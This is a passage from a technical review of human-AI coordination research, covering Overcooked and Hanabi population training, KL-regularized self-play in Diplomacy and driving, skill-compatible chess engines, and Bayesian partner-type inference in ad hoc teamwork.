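They trained 32 agents by self-play from different random starts, so that the agents would settle on different conventions. They saved each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end of training, which gave them 96 partners ranging from unskilled to expert. They then froze these partners and trained a new agent to do as well as possible with all of them. Because the partners could no longer learn, the new agent had to adjust to them.

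Training with unskilled partners helped a great deal. With a human proxy, agents trained using the full method delivered 10.6 soups per game, while those trained only with the finished experts delivered 4.7. With partners that acted at random, the scores were 8.6 and 1.0. This fits the last section's finding that Overcooked mostly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar positions, since a partner that wanders about creates many of them.

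Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play with the agents. The Fictitious Co-Play agent scored higher with them than agents trained by self-play, in an ordinary population, or with a clone of human players (p < .001 for each), and people also preferred it. It used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, although it was trained without human data. More data might have narrowed its lead over the clone-trained agent, because the researchers recorded only five human games per kitchen and split them between a training clone and a test clone.

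Separate self-play runs can still produce very similar partners, so other methods train the partners to differ. One, CoMeDi, rewards each new partner for scoring badly with the existing ones. A partner could earn that reward by sabotaging every game with an unfamiliar partner, so the method includes extra training to prevent this. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that people playing Overcooked follow several different conventions, and that only the CoMeDi agent scored higher with them than an expert human partner did (p = .045).

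### The Hanabi challenge

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge allows a direct comparison of all three approaches. Dizdarević and colleagues collected 101,096 two-player Hanabi games from hanab.live. They trained agents to imitate the players, then improved the agents with reinforcement learning that kept them close to human play. Two of these human proxies play the two-player game.

The proxies are not public, so nobody can train against them. Entrants receive 1,858 two-player games to learn from, register their experiment in advance, and get a single run of 1,000 games with the proxies over the internet. These are the researchers' own initial results, including four that the first section reported:

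| Agent | Human data used in training | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxies | 101,096 games | 22.76 | 23 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Reward training with a KL penalty | 1,858 games | 12.76 | 15 |
| Plain self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 |
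| Clone | 1,858 games | 2.12 | 0 |

Off-belief learning did better than every method that used the small set of human games. However, an agent trained with a clone built from all 101,096 games scored 22.59, almost as high as the proxies themselves. That agent had an unfair advantage because its training partner came from the same data as the proxies, but the result suggests that off-belief learning can substitute for a small amount of human data, not a large amount.

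Other-Play's median score of 19 is much higher than its mean, probably because it played well in most games but lost all its lives, and therefore all its points, in a sizeable minority. The Fictitious Co-Play agent did poorly although it had trained with 144 partners from 36 self-play runs. Hanabi allows a vast number of private codes, so learning 36 does little to prepare an agent for another. The researchers trained the Fictitious Co-Play agent only once because of the cost, so its exact score is uncertain.

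They also ran the three-player game, with proxies based on 46,525 human games. The proxies scored 20.86 with each other, and an agent trained with a clone built from all of those games scored 18.80 with the proxies. No agent that kept to the challenge's limit on human games scored above 14.62, and Other-Play scored 12.87. They had no three-player version of the off-belief agent, so the challenge shows its success with humanlike partners only in the two-player game.

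The challenge also represents a particular group of people. All the human games follow the H-Group conventions, a collection of techniques that players on the website publish and teach to one another. Players mix these techniques, so the games vary in style, but a family playing Hanabi at home would probably know none of them.

Proxies may also miss some of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared clones with real players in three Overcooked kitchens and found that the clones reproduced only part of the range of human behaviour. The proxies in the Hanabi challenge learned from far more data, but nobody has yet published a test of the same agents with real players.

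### Varied surroundings

The methods so far usually train an agent in the same kitchen or game where it will later work with people. Such an agent can do well by memorising routes. If the kitchen changes in every training game, memorised routes stop working, and the agent has to respond to where things are and what its partner is doing. Jha and colleagues used this idea to improve self-play, in a method called cross-environment cooperation.

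Agents trained in varied environments still need varied training partners, however. In Zhang and colleagues' foraging task, cross-environment agents still did worse with new partners. Training with varied partners alone was not enough either, since Fictitious Co-Play agents failed when the goals that the two agents had to reach together moved to new positions.

Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of variety. They trained several self-play agents across computer-generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of each, as in Fictitious Co-Play. They then trained a new agent with these frozen partners, again in constantly changing kitchens. Jha and colleagues had tried a similar combination without success. The new version adds a second task, predicting the game's next state. That state depends partly on the partner's move, so the agent can't predict it well without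 learning something about its partner's behavior. Without this task, scores with agents from other runs fell clearly.

In the foraging task, the combined method earned about twice as much as cross-environment training when both the partner and the goals were new. In Overcooked, it had never seen the five standard kitchens, but on average it did better in them than methods that had trained there. The researchers also tested it with 73 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. It again scored highest, and people rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating partner.

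The combined method did better with people than CoMeDi or Fictitious Co-Play, even though CoMeDi had the most varied partners. The researchers measured how much the partners in each set differed when placed in the same situation. CoMeDi's partners averaged 0.43, compared with 0.30 for the combined method and 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play. The changing kitchens and the prediction task must therefore have added something that varied partners alone did not.

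Changing the surroundings requires a way to generate new ones, which a developer may not have. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, get a similar effect by making parts of the existing environment costly. They train two policies side by side:

- The partner policy loses points for getting close to a "blocked" state, such as standing in a certain corridor, and knows which states are blocked. Its reward is the normal reward minus α / (distance to the blocked state + ε), where α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Blocking one corridor makes it learn to go round another way.
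- The main policy receives the normal reward and doesn't know what is blocked. It plays half its games with its own copies and half with these partners.

Blocking some states, such as the one where a cook picks up a plate, would make the task nearly impossible. The method therefore estimates how much each block reduces the reward and gradually stops using the blocks that reduce it most.

The benefit is easiest to see in a game where four agents start in the middle of a grid and must reach four different destinations. They can divide the destinations in 24 ways, each a possible convention. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other training runs. Fictitious Co-Play raised the second score to 236, and state blocking raised it to 957. In Coordination Ring, state-blocking agents scored 316 with agents from other runs, compared with 175 for cross-environment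 training and 166 for Fictitious Co-Play.

Kang and colleagues also had 40 people play with the agents in all five Overcooked kitchens. State blocking scored highest in every kitchen and led to the fewest collisions per delivery. The researchers tuned their method for each environment, which may have helped. Zhang and colleagues did not include state blocking in their later comparison, so it's unclear which of the two methods works better with people.

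Older methods do much worse in the newer Overcooked kitchens, where one cook has to tell the other which recipe to make. In the kitchen where self-play agents scored −55 with agents from other runs, Chirra and colleagues list scores of 4 for Other-Play, 46 for Fictitious Co-Play and 137 for programs written by GPT-6 Astra. Success in the original kitchens, where both cooks can see everything, is weak evidence that a method will work in games that depend on communication.

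### When human conventions are arbitrary

All these methods assume that an agent can prepare for people by studying the game. That works if people's conventions follow from the game itself, or if the agent can handle any convention it meets. Neither condition holds when two cars approach each other on a narrow road and each driver must choose left or right without seeing what the other will do. In Britain, nearly everyone goes left, so an agent that goes left is nearly always safe.

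Other-Play cannot find this out. Swapping left and right leaves the game unchanged, so in training the agent's partner is equally likely to go either way, and every policy earns 0.5 on average. Off-belief learning does no better. Hu and colleagues point out that when both players choose at once, their method is the same as self-play and may settle on either side. Making one player choose first in secret restores a unique answer, but the second player then assumes that the first chose at random, so both sides look equally good and each player picks one at random.

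A population method would train the agent with some partners that go left and some that go right. The agent could then learn to follow a partner whose habit it has already seen, but it would still have to guess at the first meeting, and on a road one wrong guess could cause a crash. Watching a single British driver beforehand would be enough for the agent to learn which side to take in Britain.

Hanabi is in between, because people's conventions are partly sensible and partly arbitrary. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, compared 425 human games with games between off-belief agents, using a measure from *The Convention Gap* (2026). For every card played, they calculated how likely it was to fail given only what the rules guaranteed the player knew, then subtracted how often such plays actually failed. A large gap suggests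 that players knew more than the literal content of the hints, presumably because they shared conventions.

The gap was 26 percentage points for people, 22 for level-5 off-belief agents and 2 for level-1 agents. In the most common situation, where a player immediately plays a card whose colour their partner has just hinted, the gap was 41 points for people and 40 for level-5 agents. The level-5 agents had learned on their own that a colour hint means "play this card", which may be why off-belief learning does so well with the human proxies.

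But people also use the finesse, in which one player hints at a card to signal that the other should play a different card. The convention fixes that card's position in the hand in advance. A play fits this pattern when a player plays a card that no hint has touched, right after a colour hint about another card. Based on the literal information, 70% of these plays should have failed, but only 6% did. Level-5 agents hardly ever made them. Off-belief learning builds on what a hint reveals about the cards it touches, and the rules don't determine which other card a finesse should point to.

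Level-5 agents play well together without knowing the finesse, averaging 24.2 points compared with 18.5 in the human games. They run into trouble when a human partner gives a finesse and they take it as an ordinary hint. Tests with clones of human players may hide this problem. Fukushima and Puphal found that such clones kept the common conventions but lost the ones that only people used. If the proxies in the Hanabi challenge lost them too, a score of 21.04 with the proxies would overstate how well an agent plays with experienced people.

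An agent can also learn a convention from a description. Chirra and colleagues gave language models the basic H-Group conventions in plain English and had them write programs to play Hanabi. The programs played better than earlier methods with a bot that follows those conventions, but worse than the best agents when paired with copies of themselves. The researchers then trained agents by self-play with a penalty for departing from such a program. With both that bot and the human proxies, these agents scored higher than every other method tested. The researchers ran this test themselves, not as an official challenge entry, and it involved no real players.

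This method still uses some human data, because the written conventions are information about people. They are much easier to obtain than 100,000 recorded games, but they exist only because Hanabi players wrote them down. Most of the habits that people bring to a kitchen or a junction have no comparable written guide.

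## How much human data makes a reward-trained agent fit in?

A developer who has some human data can train an agent by reward and penalize it for departing from what people do. In one simulated driving test, such an agent caused two-thirds fewer collisions when its training included 30 minutes of recorded human driving. Agents in other games seem to need much more data. The amount depends largely on what the agent has to learn from the data, and it is smallest when the agent can learn the skill from reward and needs human data only to learn the convention.

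### Why copying people is not enough

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, cloned 30 minutes of driving from a public collection of traffic recordings made by Waymo, a self-driving car company. In recorded situations, the clone chose the driver's action 97–99% of the time. But a scene lasts 80 steps, and a clone that makes a mistake on 2% of steps would complete a scene without one only about 20% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent. Most of these mistakes are tiny, but they can start the kind of drift described in the first section. When the clone controlled a car in new scenes, it reached its destination only 44% of the time. It left the road in 19% of trials and hit another vehicle in 14%.

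Collisions become less frequent with more training data, but slowly. Cornelisse and colleagues trained SMART, a leading imitation model, on different amounts of Waymo data. The model caused a collision in 12.5% of test scenes after learning from 30 minutes of driving, 3.3% after 30 hours, and 1.6% after 52 days.

Clones also have trouble copying skills that depend on planning. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) notes that the version of Maia trained on chess players rated 1900–1999 is clearly weaker than those players, except in very fast games. Maia picks its moves without looking ahead, which people have time to do in slower games.

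### The price of departing from human habits

Jacob and colleagues proposed a method called piKL, which starts from a clone and improves on it without moving too far away. Let τ(*a*) be the probability that the clone takes action *a*, and let Q(*a*) be the total reward the agent expects if it takes that action. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log [π(a) / τ(a)].

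The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence of the agent's policy from the clone's, and λ is the penalty per unit of divergence.

At the best policy, the agent cannot gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. Adding a little probability to action *a* changes the total at a rate of

Q(a) − λ log [π(a) / τ(a)] − λ,

so this quantity must be the same for every action the agent uses. Setting it equal for two actions *a* and *b* and rearranging gives

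π(a) / π(b) = [τ(a) / τ(b)] · exp[(Q(a) − Q(b)) / λ].

The agent's policy π(*a*) is proportional to τ(*a*) · exp(Q(*a*)/λ). The agent starts with the human odds and shifts them towards actions that earn more reward.

Suppose people at a certain junction wait 90% of the time and go 10% of the time, and the agent expects a reward of 1.0 from waiting and 1.2 from going. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, the agent still waits 86% of the time. It waits 55% of the time at λ = 0.1 and almost never at λ = 0.02. A weak penalty therefore can't preserve a human habit if the agent would get much more reward by abandoning it.

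It can, however, determine which of two equally good conventions the agents adopt. In the left-right game, an agent whose copy starts out going left 49% of the time would normally end up going right. Suppose 90% of people go left. Left earns 0.49 and right earns 0.51, so even at λ = 0.02 the rule makes the agent go left 77% of the time. Once its copy does the same, going left earns more, and both settle on the human side. The human data only has to make left the more common choice early in training, because after that reward favors left too. This is probably a large part of why a little data can have a big effect.

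The calculation is harder when several players move at once, because the value of an action depends on what the others do. In each round of Jacob and colleagues' algorithm, every player chooses an action by the rule above, using the average rewards so far, and then updates those averages. The final policy is the average over all the rounds. They proved that, with enough rounds, its KL divergence from the clone is at most D/λ, where D is an upper bound on the player's reward. Doubling λ halves this limit.

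The first test was in chess, using an ordinary search that favours the moves a human model suggests, which has much the same effect as a KL penalty. With the right settings, search raised the share of human moves that the strongest Maia model predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3%, and the version with search won most of its games against plain Maia. Strong players look ahead, so adding search makes an imitator more like them. In Diplomacy, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted human moves about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it predicted human moves better and scored higher than search without a penalty.

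No people took part in those tests. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* describes a later engine that also adds search to a model of human play, and reports online games against players rated from 1000 to 2600. The engine's strength differed from its opponents' by an average of only 49 rating points. This is good evidence that such an engine can match people's skill, though chess opponents don't have to coordinate.

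### Tests with people in Diplomacy and Hanabi

Bakhtin and colleagues added piKL to the self-play method behind DORA, the Diplomacy agent that learned without human data. During training, piKL's penalty kept the new agent close to the anchor, a fixed policy trained to imitate human players.

They also replaced the single λ with a range, since some people play more predictably than others. When the finished agent, Diplodocus, plans a move, it assumes that each player's λ could be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, but it plays by the lowest value itself. It therefore mostly pursues reward, while expecting the others to stick to human habits to varying degrees. On the first turn it uses higher values, which makes its openings more varied and humanlike.

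The tournament mentioned earlier had 200 games with 62 people. It included two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different ranges of λ, and BRBot, which was trained to maximize its reward in games with six clones. The ranks below are based on ratings that adjust for opponents' strength and each player's assigned country.

| Player | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
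| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and a version of it as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large compared with the standard errors in the table, but the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot is not, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. In games among a varied pool of AI agents, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, and BRBot scored 18%. So learning to play with humanlike players clearly helps an agent play with people, but it is uncertain from the tournament how much the agent gains by also keeping its own play humanlike.

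Hanabi gives a similar picture. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, cloned the players of about 235,000 online games and built an agent called piKL3 in three steps:

- They used piKL search to turn the clone into a set of human models with different skill levels.
- They trained an agent by reward with those models as partners, adding a small penalty for unusual moves.
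- During real games, they added a search that mainly prevents serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

Hu and colleagues compared piKL3 with an agent that had simply been trained by reward with the original clone. That agent scored 23.19 with the clone, while two copies of the clone scored 19.72 together. Hu and colleagues suspected that the agent had learned to exploit the clone's quirks, which real players would not share.

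Each of 56 people then played one game with each agent and one with a human expert. They averaged 17.2 points with piKL3, 16.7 with the simpler agent and 14.5 with the expert, with standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5. The difference between the two agents could easily be due to chance. Experts later played more than 100 games with each agent. They averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and 21.2 with the simpler agent (p = .097), and got a perfect score in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the simpler agent (p = .058). The penalty and the search may well help, but training with a good clone had already brought most of the benefit.

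A KL penalty also depends on a good clone. In the Hanabi challenge, the agent trained with a penalty did much worse with the human proxies than the agent trained with a clone as its partner. The human games given to entrants may have been too few for a clone to learn all the situations in which Hanabi players use their conventions.

### From board games to traffic

Cornelisse and Vinitsky brought this approach to driving, using their 30-minute clone as the anchor. They trained a car by self-play in 200 recorded scenes, with a reward only for reaching its destination, and minimised

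(1 − λ) · reward-training loss + λ · KL penalty.

They then tested it in 10,000 new scenes, where it controlled one car while every other vehicle repeated its recorded movements.

| Agent | Reached destination | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 44% | 19% | 14% |
| Self-play | 67% | 7% | 27% |
| Self-play with a KL penalty | 76% | 9% | 15% |

When copies of the same agent controlled all the cars, both self-play agents reached their destinations about 86% of the time. The penalty therefore helped mainly in unfamiliar traffic, as one would expect if it had moved the agent towards human conventions.

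The agent also avoided some of the clone's faults. The human actions in the data were imprecise, and replaying them in the simulator took cars off the road more than 12% of the time. In the same scenes, the agent left the road in about 4–6% of trials, because doing so prevented it from earning its reward. Still, the agent crashed in 15% of new scenes, which is far from safe. One limitation was the slow simulator, which allowed only 140 million steps of experience in five days.

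*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh et al., 2025) used a much better anchor, a large imitation model trained on the full Waymo dataset. The anchor received the whole scene as input, while the agent observed only its own surroundings. Besides a KL penalty, the agent received a reward of log τ(*a*) for each action, which is higher for actions that people often take. On a Waymo measure of how realistically simulated vehicles move, the agent scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model. Because the anchor was trained on the whole dataset, the result doesn't show how little data would be enough.

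### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues addressed that question in June 2026 with a method they call spiced self-play. They trained clones on 67 scenes (about 10 minutes of driving), 200 scenes (about 30 minutes), 1,200 scenes (about 3 hours) and 12,000 scenes (about 30 hours). The clones learned only from the expert driver of the car that recorded each scene. Each clone then served as the fixed anchor for a new agent that learned by self-play, with copies of the agent controlling everyone on the road. Training for 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving, took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

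The training loss is the one given in the first section, with λ = 0.075. Its penalty swaps τ and π relative to piKL's, as in the 2024 driving study. It weights each action by how often the clone takes it, so the penalty is large when the agent drops a common human action. In piKL, the weights are the agent's own probabilities, so the penalty is large when the agent does things the clone hardly ever does.

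In the junction example, a car with the reversed penalty waits 85% of the time at λ = 0.5, almost the same as with piKL. At λ = 0.02, it still waits 9% of the time, while the piKL car waits only about 0.04% of the time. The reversed penalty also lets an agent use a good action that the clone never takes, which piKL forbids. This could be useful when the clone was trained on only 30 minutes of driving. However, Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form of the penalty made little difference in their games, and the driving studies did not compare the two directions.

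Cornelisse and colleagues tested the cars in 10,000 new scenes with replayed traffic. They counted a collision as the car's fault if the other vehicle was in front of the car and the car was moving towards it.

| Method | Human driving data | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
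| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to 0.7%, less than half the rate of the imitation model trained on the full dataset. The remaining collisions were also less severe. Only 2% of them changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, enough to make serious injury much more likely, compared with 23% without human data. Adding more data made little difference to at-fault collisions.

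The car anchored to the 30-minute clone learned to steer and avoid obstacles from reward, so the clone only had to supply a rough model of how fast people drive and when they wait. On its own, the clone completed only 37% of its trips without a collision or leaving the road, while the car anchored to it completed 97%.

The car trained with human data left the road more than twice as often as the one trained without it. This almost exactly cancelled the reduction in collisions, so both completed about 97% of their trips without colliding or leaving the road. With only 10 minutes of data, collisions of all kinds rose from 2.7% to 3.9%, even though at-fault collisions fell. Ten minutes of driving may be too little for a useful anchor, since the clone trained on it completed only 24% of its own trips.

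The 30-minute figure also leaves out some data that came from people. The car trained in up to 50,000 recorded scenes, which supplied the roads and each vehicle's starting position and destination. At nine seconds each, those scenes add up to 125 hours of traffic. With the same 30-minute anchor but only 10 training scenes, the car caused a collision in 14% of tests. Maps and starting positions are much easier to collect than good recordings of how people drive, but the method needs many of them.

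The advantage over imitation was smaller in difficult traffic. In the 200 test scenes where the most vehicles crossed the car's path, the at-fault collision rate was 4.9% for the reward-trained agent without human data, 2.6% with 30 minutes of it, and 2.7% for an imitation model trained on the full dataset. The agent trained with 30 minutes of human data still completed more trips than the imitation model, but the two were practically tied on at-fault collisions, even though Cornelisse and colleagues write that their method keeps its lead in these scenes.

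### What replayed traffic leaves out

A replayed vehicle follows its recorded path whatever the test car does. If the test car slows down, a person behind it would usually brake, but a replayed vehicle drives into it. Subtracting at-fault collisions from all collisions leaves 0.6% for the car trained without human data, 1.3% for the 30-minute car and 2.5% for the 10-minute car. The cars with an anchor drove more slowly and waited more often, which may explain the difference, since vehicles that could not respond probably hit them more often.

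Excluding those collisions is reasonable if a real driver would have avoided them. But it could hide a problem, because a car that stops in an unexpected place may cause an accident without being at fault under this definition.

An agent can also do well in replayed traffic by learning that nobody will react to it. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some cars directly in replayed traffic. These cars caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of replay tests, a lower rate than any spiced car's, but in 0.8–1.2% of tests with copies of themselves. Spiced cars did well in both settings.

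The researchers also used simulated cars that react to other vehicles, braking according to a fixed rule for keeping a safe distance. In the 200 difficult scenes, 30 minutes of human data reduced at-fault collisions with these cars from 3.8% to 2.8%, a smaller improvement than with replayed traffic. The cars' simple rule captures little of how people negotiate a junction.

The main limitation of replay is that the recorded drivers never saw the test car. A driver who follows conventions can predict other people and be predicted by them, but replay can test only the first of these. If real drivers find a reward-trained car easier to understand when some human data is added to its training, replay will understate the benefits of adding it. Replay will also miss any new confusion the car causes. No real drivers have yet shared a road with these cars, even in a simulator.

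### A strong chess engine with a weak partner

A KL penalty makes an agent act more like a person. Alternatively, an agent can keep its own style and choose actions that a humanlike partner can follow up. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested this in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) by pairing strong chess engines with a version of Maia that imitates players rated about 1100.

The experiments used two kinds of team chess. In the tag-team game, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner makes it, and the partners can't consult each other. In hand-and-brain chess, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner decides which one to move and where. The opposing team was always Leela, playing at a rating of about 3050, with its own copy of Maia.

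The researchers built three partners for Maia:

- **Tree** adds search to Maia itself, so it looks ahead on the assumption that everyone plays like Maia. It does not use a strong engine at all.
- **Expector** looks two moves ahead in the tag-team game. It considers all four ways the coin tosses could fall, predicts what each player would do, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand-and-brain chess, it considers the moves Maia might make with each type of piece and names the type with the best average.
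- **Attuned** is Leela with further training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

The table gives their scores, counting a draw as half a win, so 50% means the teams are equal. The last column is for the tag-team versions. Hamade and colleagues list two slightly different scores for some hand-and-brain results, which the table shows as ranges.

| Maia's partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
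|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 55–56.5% | 14% |
| Attuned | 55% | 55–56% | 12.5% |
| Another Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three engines beat Leela in both team games, although they lost badly to it in ordinary chess. Their weakness and similarity to Maia don't explain this, because a second Maia was a very poor partner.

In the tag-team game, Expector's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's. They lowered its team's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But the moves of Expector's Maia partner lowered it by only 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's Maia partner. This difference more than made up for Expector's weaker moves.

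Much of that difference came from setting traps for the opposing Maia. A version of Expector that only tried to trick the opponent scored 62.5%, while one that only tried to help its partner scored 57%. In hand-and-brain chess, Tree's choices of piece made its own partner's moves slightly worse on average, and it won partly by provoking mistakes from the other team. These scores therefore measure how well an engine exploits humanlike opponents as well as how well it cooperates with a humanlike partner. A common-payoff game has no opponents to trick, so only helping the partner would improve the score.

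The engines also had the advantage of being designed for the exact model they would play with. When Hamade and colleagues replaced both Maias with a version that imitates players rated about 1900, Tree's tag-team score fell to 41.5%. They suggest that engines designed for weak players take risks to set traps that better players don't fall for. Expector did better. They also tested it with 23 clones of individual players, giving it only a general model of players with a similar rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it clearly beat Leela's team with 18 of the 23.

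The researchers did not test their engines with people. People did play hand-and-brain chess with an AI teammate in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), but the teammate was always a Maia set to a rating of 1500, so the experiment can't show whether people would do better with a partner like Expector.

In their last test, Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a version of Stockfish weakened to the same playing strength. Stockfish makes different mistakes, and both Expector and Attuned now lost to Leela's team, scoring 44%. When the researchers gave Expector a model of the weakened Stockfish instead, it scored 55%.

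## How can an agent tell what kind of partner it has?

The chess engine at the end of the last section did badly with an unfamiliar partner until the researchers gave it a model of that partner. An agent that meets a stranger has to work out such a model itself by watching what the stranger does. It can do this in a few moves if it already knows what kinds of partner it might meet. If the real partner is of some other kind, the agent can become very confident in a wrong model.

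### The ad hoc teamwork problem

*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) introduced the problem of ad hoc teamwork with the example of a bicycle accident in a foreign park. Several strangers rush to help the injured cyclist. They share a goal, but nobody knows who has a phone, who knows first aid or who can run fast, and they don't all speak the same language. The researchers challenged their field to build an agent that could join such a group and be useful.

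They also proposed a way to compare two agents. Each agent in turn replaces a randomly chosen member of a team that can do the task, and the comparison is repeated with many teams and tasks. The agent with the higher total score is the better teammate, but only for that pool of partners. An agent that wins in a pool of self-play agents could lose in a pool of people.

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines ad hoc teamwork by three assumptions. The agent can't arrange anything with its teammates beforehand, it can't change how they work, and it shares a goal with them. Teammates may have other goals too, as long as these don't conflict with the shared one.

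### Keeping a list of partner types

The classic solution is to give the agent a list of partner types. A type can be any program that takes in what has happened so far and gives a probability for each move the partner could make. Experts can write the types by hand, or developers can learn them from recorded games or generate them by reinforcement learning. One project that Mirsky and colleagues describe used programs that students had written for an assignment as its types.

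Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, analyse a general version of this method. The agent starts with a probability for each type. After every move, it multiplies each type's probability by the chance that a partner of that type would have made the move, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It values each of its own actions *a* at

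Σ P(type | moves so far) · Σ P(*b* | type) · Q(*a*, *b*),

where *b* is the partner's next move and Q(*a*, *b*) is the reward the agent expects, now and later, if the two actions happen together. The agent picks the action with the highest value. It therefore responds to the whole mixture of types, not only to the likeliest one.

Suppose the list has two types. A humanlike partner makes the conventional move 90% of the time and a self-play partner makes it 30% of the time. The agent thinks the two equally likely, then sees three conventional moves in a row. The probability that its partner is humanlike is now

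0.5 × 0.9³ / (0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.3³) = 0.3645 / 0.378 ≈ 96%.

The agent expects another conventional move with a probability of about 88%. Three moves were enough because the two types behave so differently.

### When the real partner is not on the list

Albrecht and colleagues proved that an agent using this method will eventually predict its partner correctly if the partner's true type is on the list, has a starting probability above zero and never changes. A real partner's type may not be on the list.

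Suppose the partner makes the conventional move 60% of the time. A conventional move is three times as likely to come from the humanlike type, but an unconventional one is seven times as likely to come from the self-play type. After ten moves, six of them conventional, the odds that the partner is humanlike are 3⁶ to 7⁴, or 729 to 2,401, and the probability has fallen to 23%. After 50 moves in the same proportion, it is about 0.3%.

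The partner is exactly halfway between the two types, but the agent is almost certain that it has a self-play partner. The tipping point is about 64%, so a slightly more conventional partner would have made the agent almost certain of the opposite.

Learning has also made the agent's predictions worse. With even odds, it expected the conventional move 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% of the time, which was correct. After 50 moves, it expects that move only about 30% of the time. In the left-right game, with left as the conventional side, the agent would now go right and earn 0.4 on average, instead of the 0.6 it would earn by going left.

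This happens because the probabilities have to add up to 1 even if every type on the list fits badly. Albrecht and colleagues stress that the probabilities show which type fits best but can't show whether any type is true.

A wrong list of possible partners doesn't always do harm. In one of their examples, the task is finished as soon as both players choose the same side, and the partner alternates, starting with left. The agent's list contains a partner who always goes right and another who repeats left, right, right. Neither matches the real partner, but all three go right on the second move, so the agent succeeds. If the list contains only a partner who alternates starting with right, the agent picks the wrong side every time and never finishes, although it always expects to succeed on the next move.

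An agent can guard against this by checking whether the type it considers most likely could plausibly have produced the moves it has seen. Albrecht and colleagues do this by simulating moves from that type and comparing them with the real ones. In the 60% example, a self-play partner should make about 15 conventional moves in 50, give or take three, and a humanlike partner about 45, give or take two. The agent has seen 30, so it can reject both. It could then play cautiously, or add a type that learns how often this partner makes each move.

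The list can also describe a partner's habits rather than its abilities. If a partner never carries the heavy box, it may prefer other jobs or be unable to lift it. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that infers what its partner can do. The agent guesses a set of abilities, works out how a team with those abilities would do the task, and compares the result with what happened. This helps with new tasks because abilities carry over to them, while a habit learned in one kitchen may not.

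The first version compared each guess with a single ideal plan. It had trouble with 225 recordings of 15 people playing Overcooked, because people often did other reasonable things instead. Comparing each guess with several plans made the estimates much better. The agent only analysed these recordings, so the test doesn't show whether people would find it a better partner.

### Learning the types from data

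Writing a list by hand is hard when partners can differ in many small ways. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, introduced an agent called TALENTS that learns its own list. A longer account, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), gives the details:

- The researchers recorded several hundred games between varied AI agents, with no human data.
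- They trained a neural network to compress 50 steps of an agent's play into eight numbers and to predict its next 50 actions from them. Agents with similar habits get similar numbers.
- They sorted these sets of numbers into clusters, which serve as the types. One kitchen had 11.
- They trained a single agent with simulated partners from every cluster, telling it each time which cluster the partner came from.

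When TALENTS meets a new partner, nobody tells it the cluster. Each cluster predicts the partner's next move, and its weight *w* rises or falls with the probability *p* that it gave to the real one. The agent then plays the response it learned for the leading cluster. After each move, the weights change in two steps:

1. *w* becomes *w* · *p*^η, and the agent rescales the weights to add up to 1.
2. *w* becomes (1 − α) · *w* + α / K, where K is the number of clusters.

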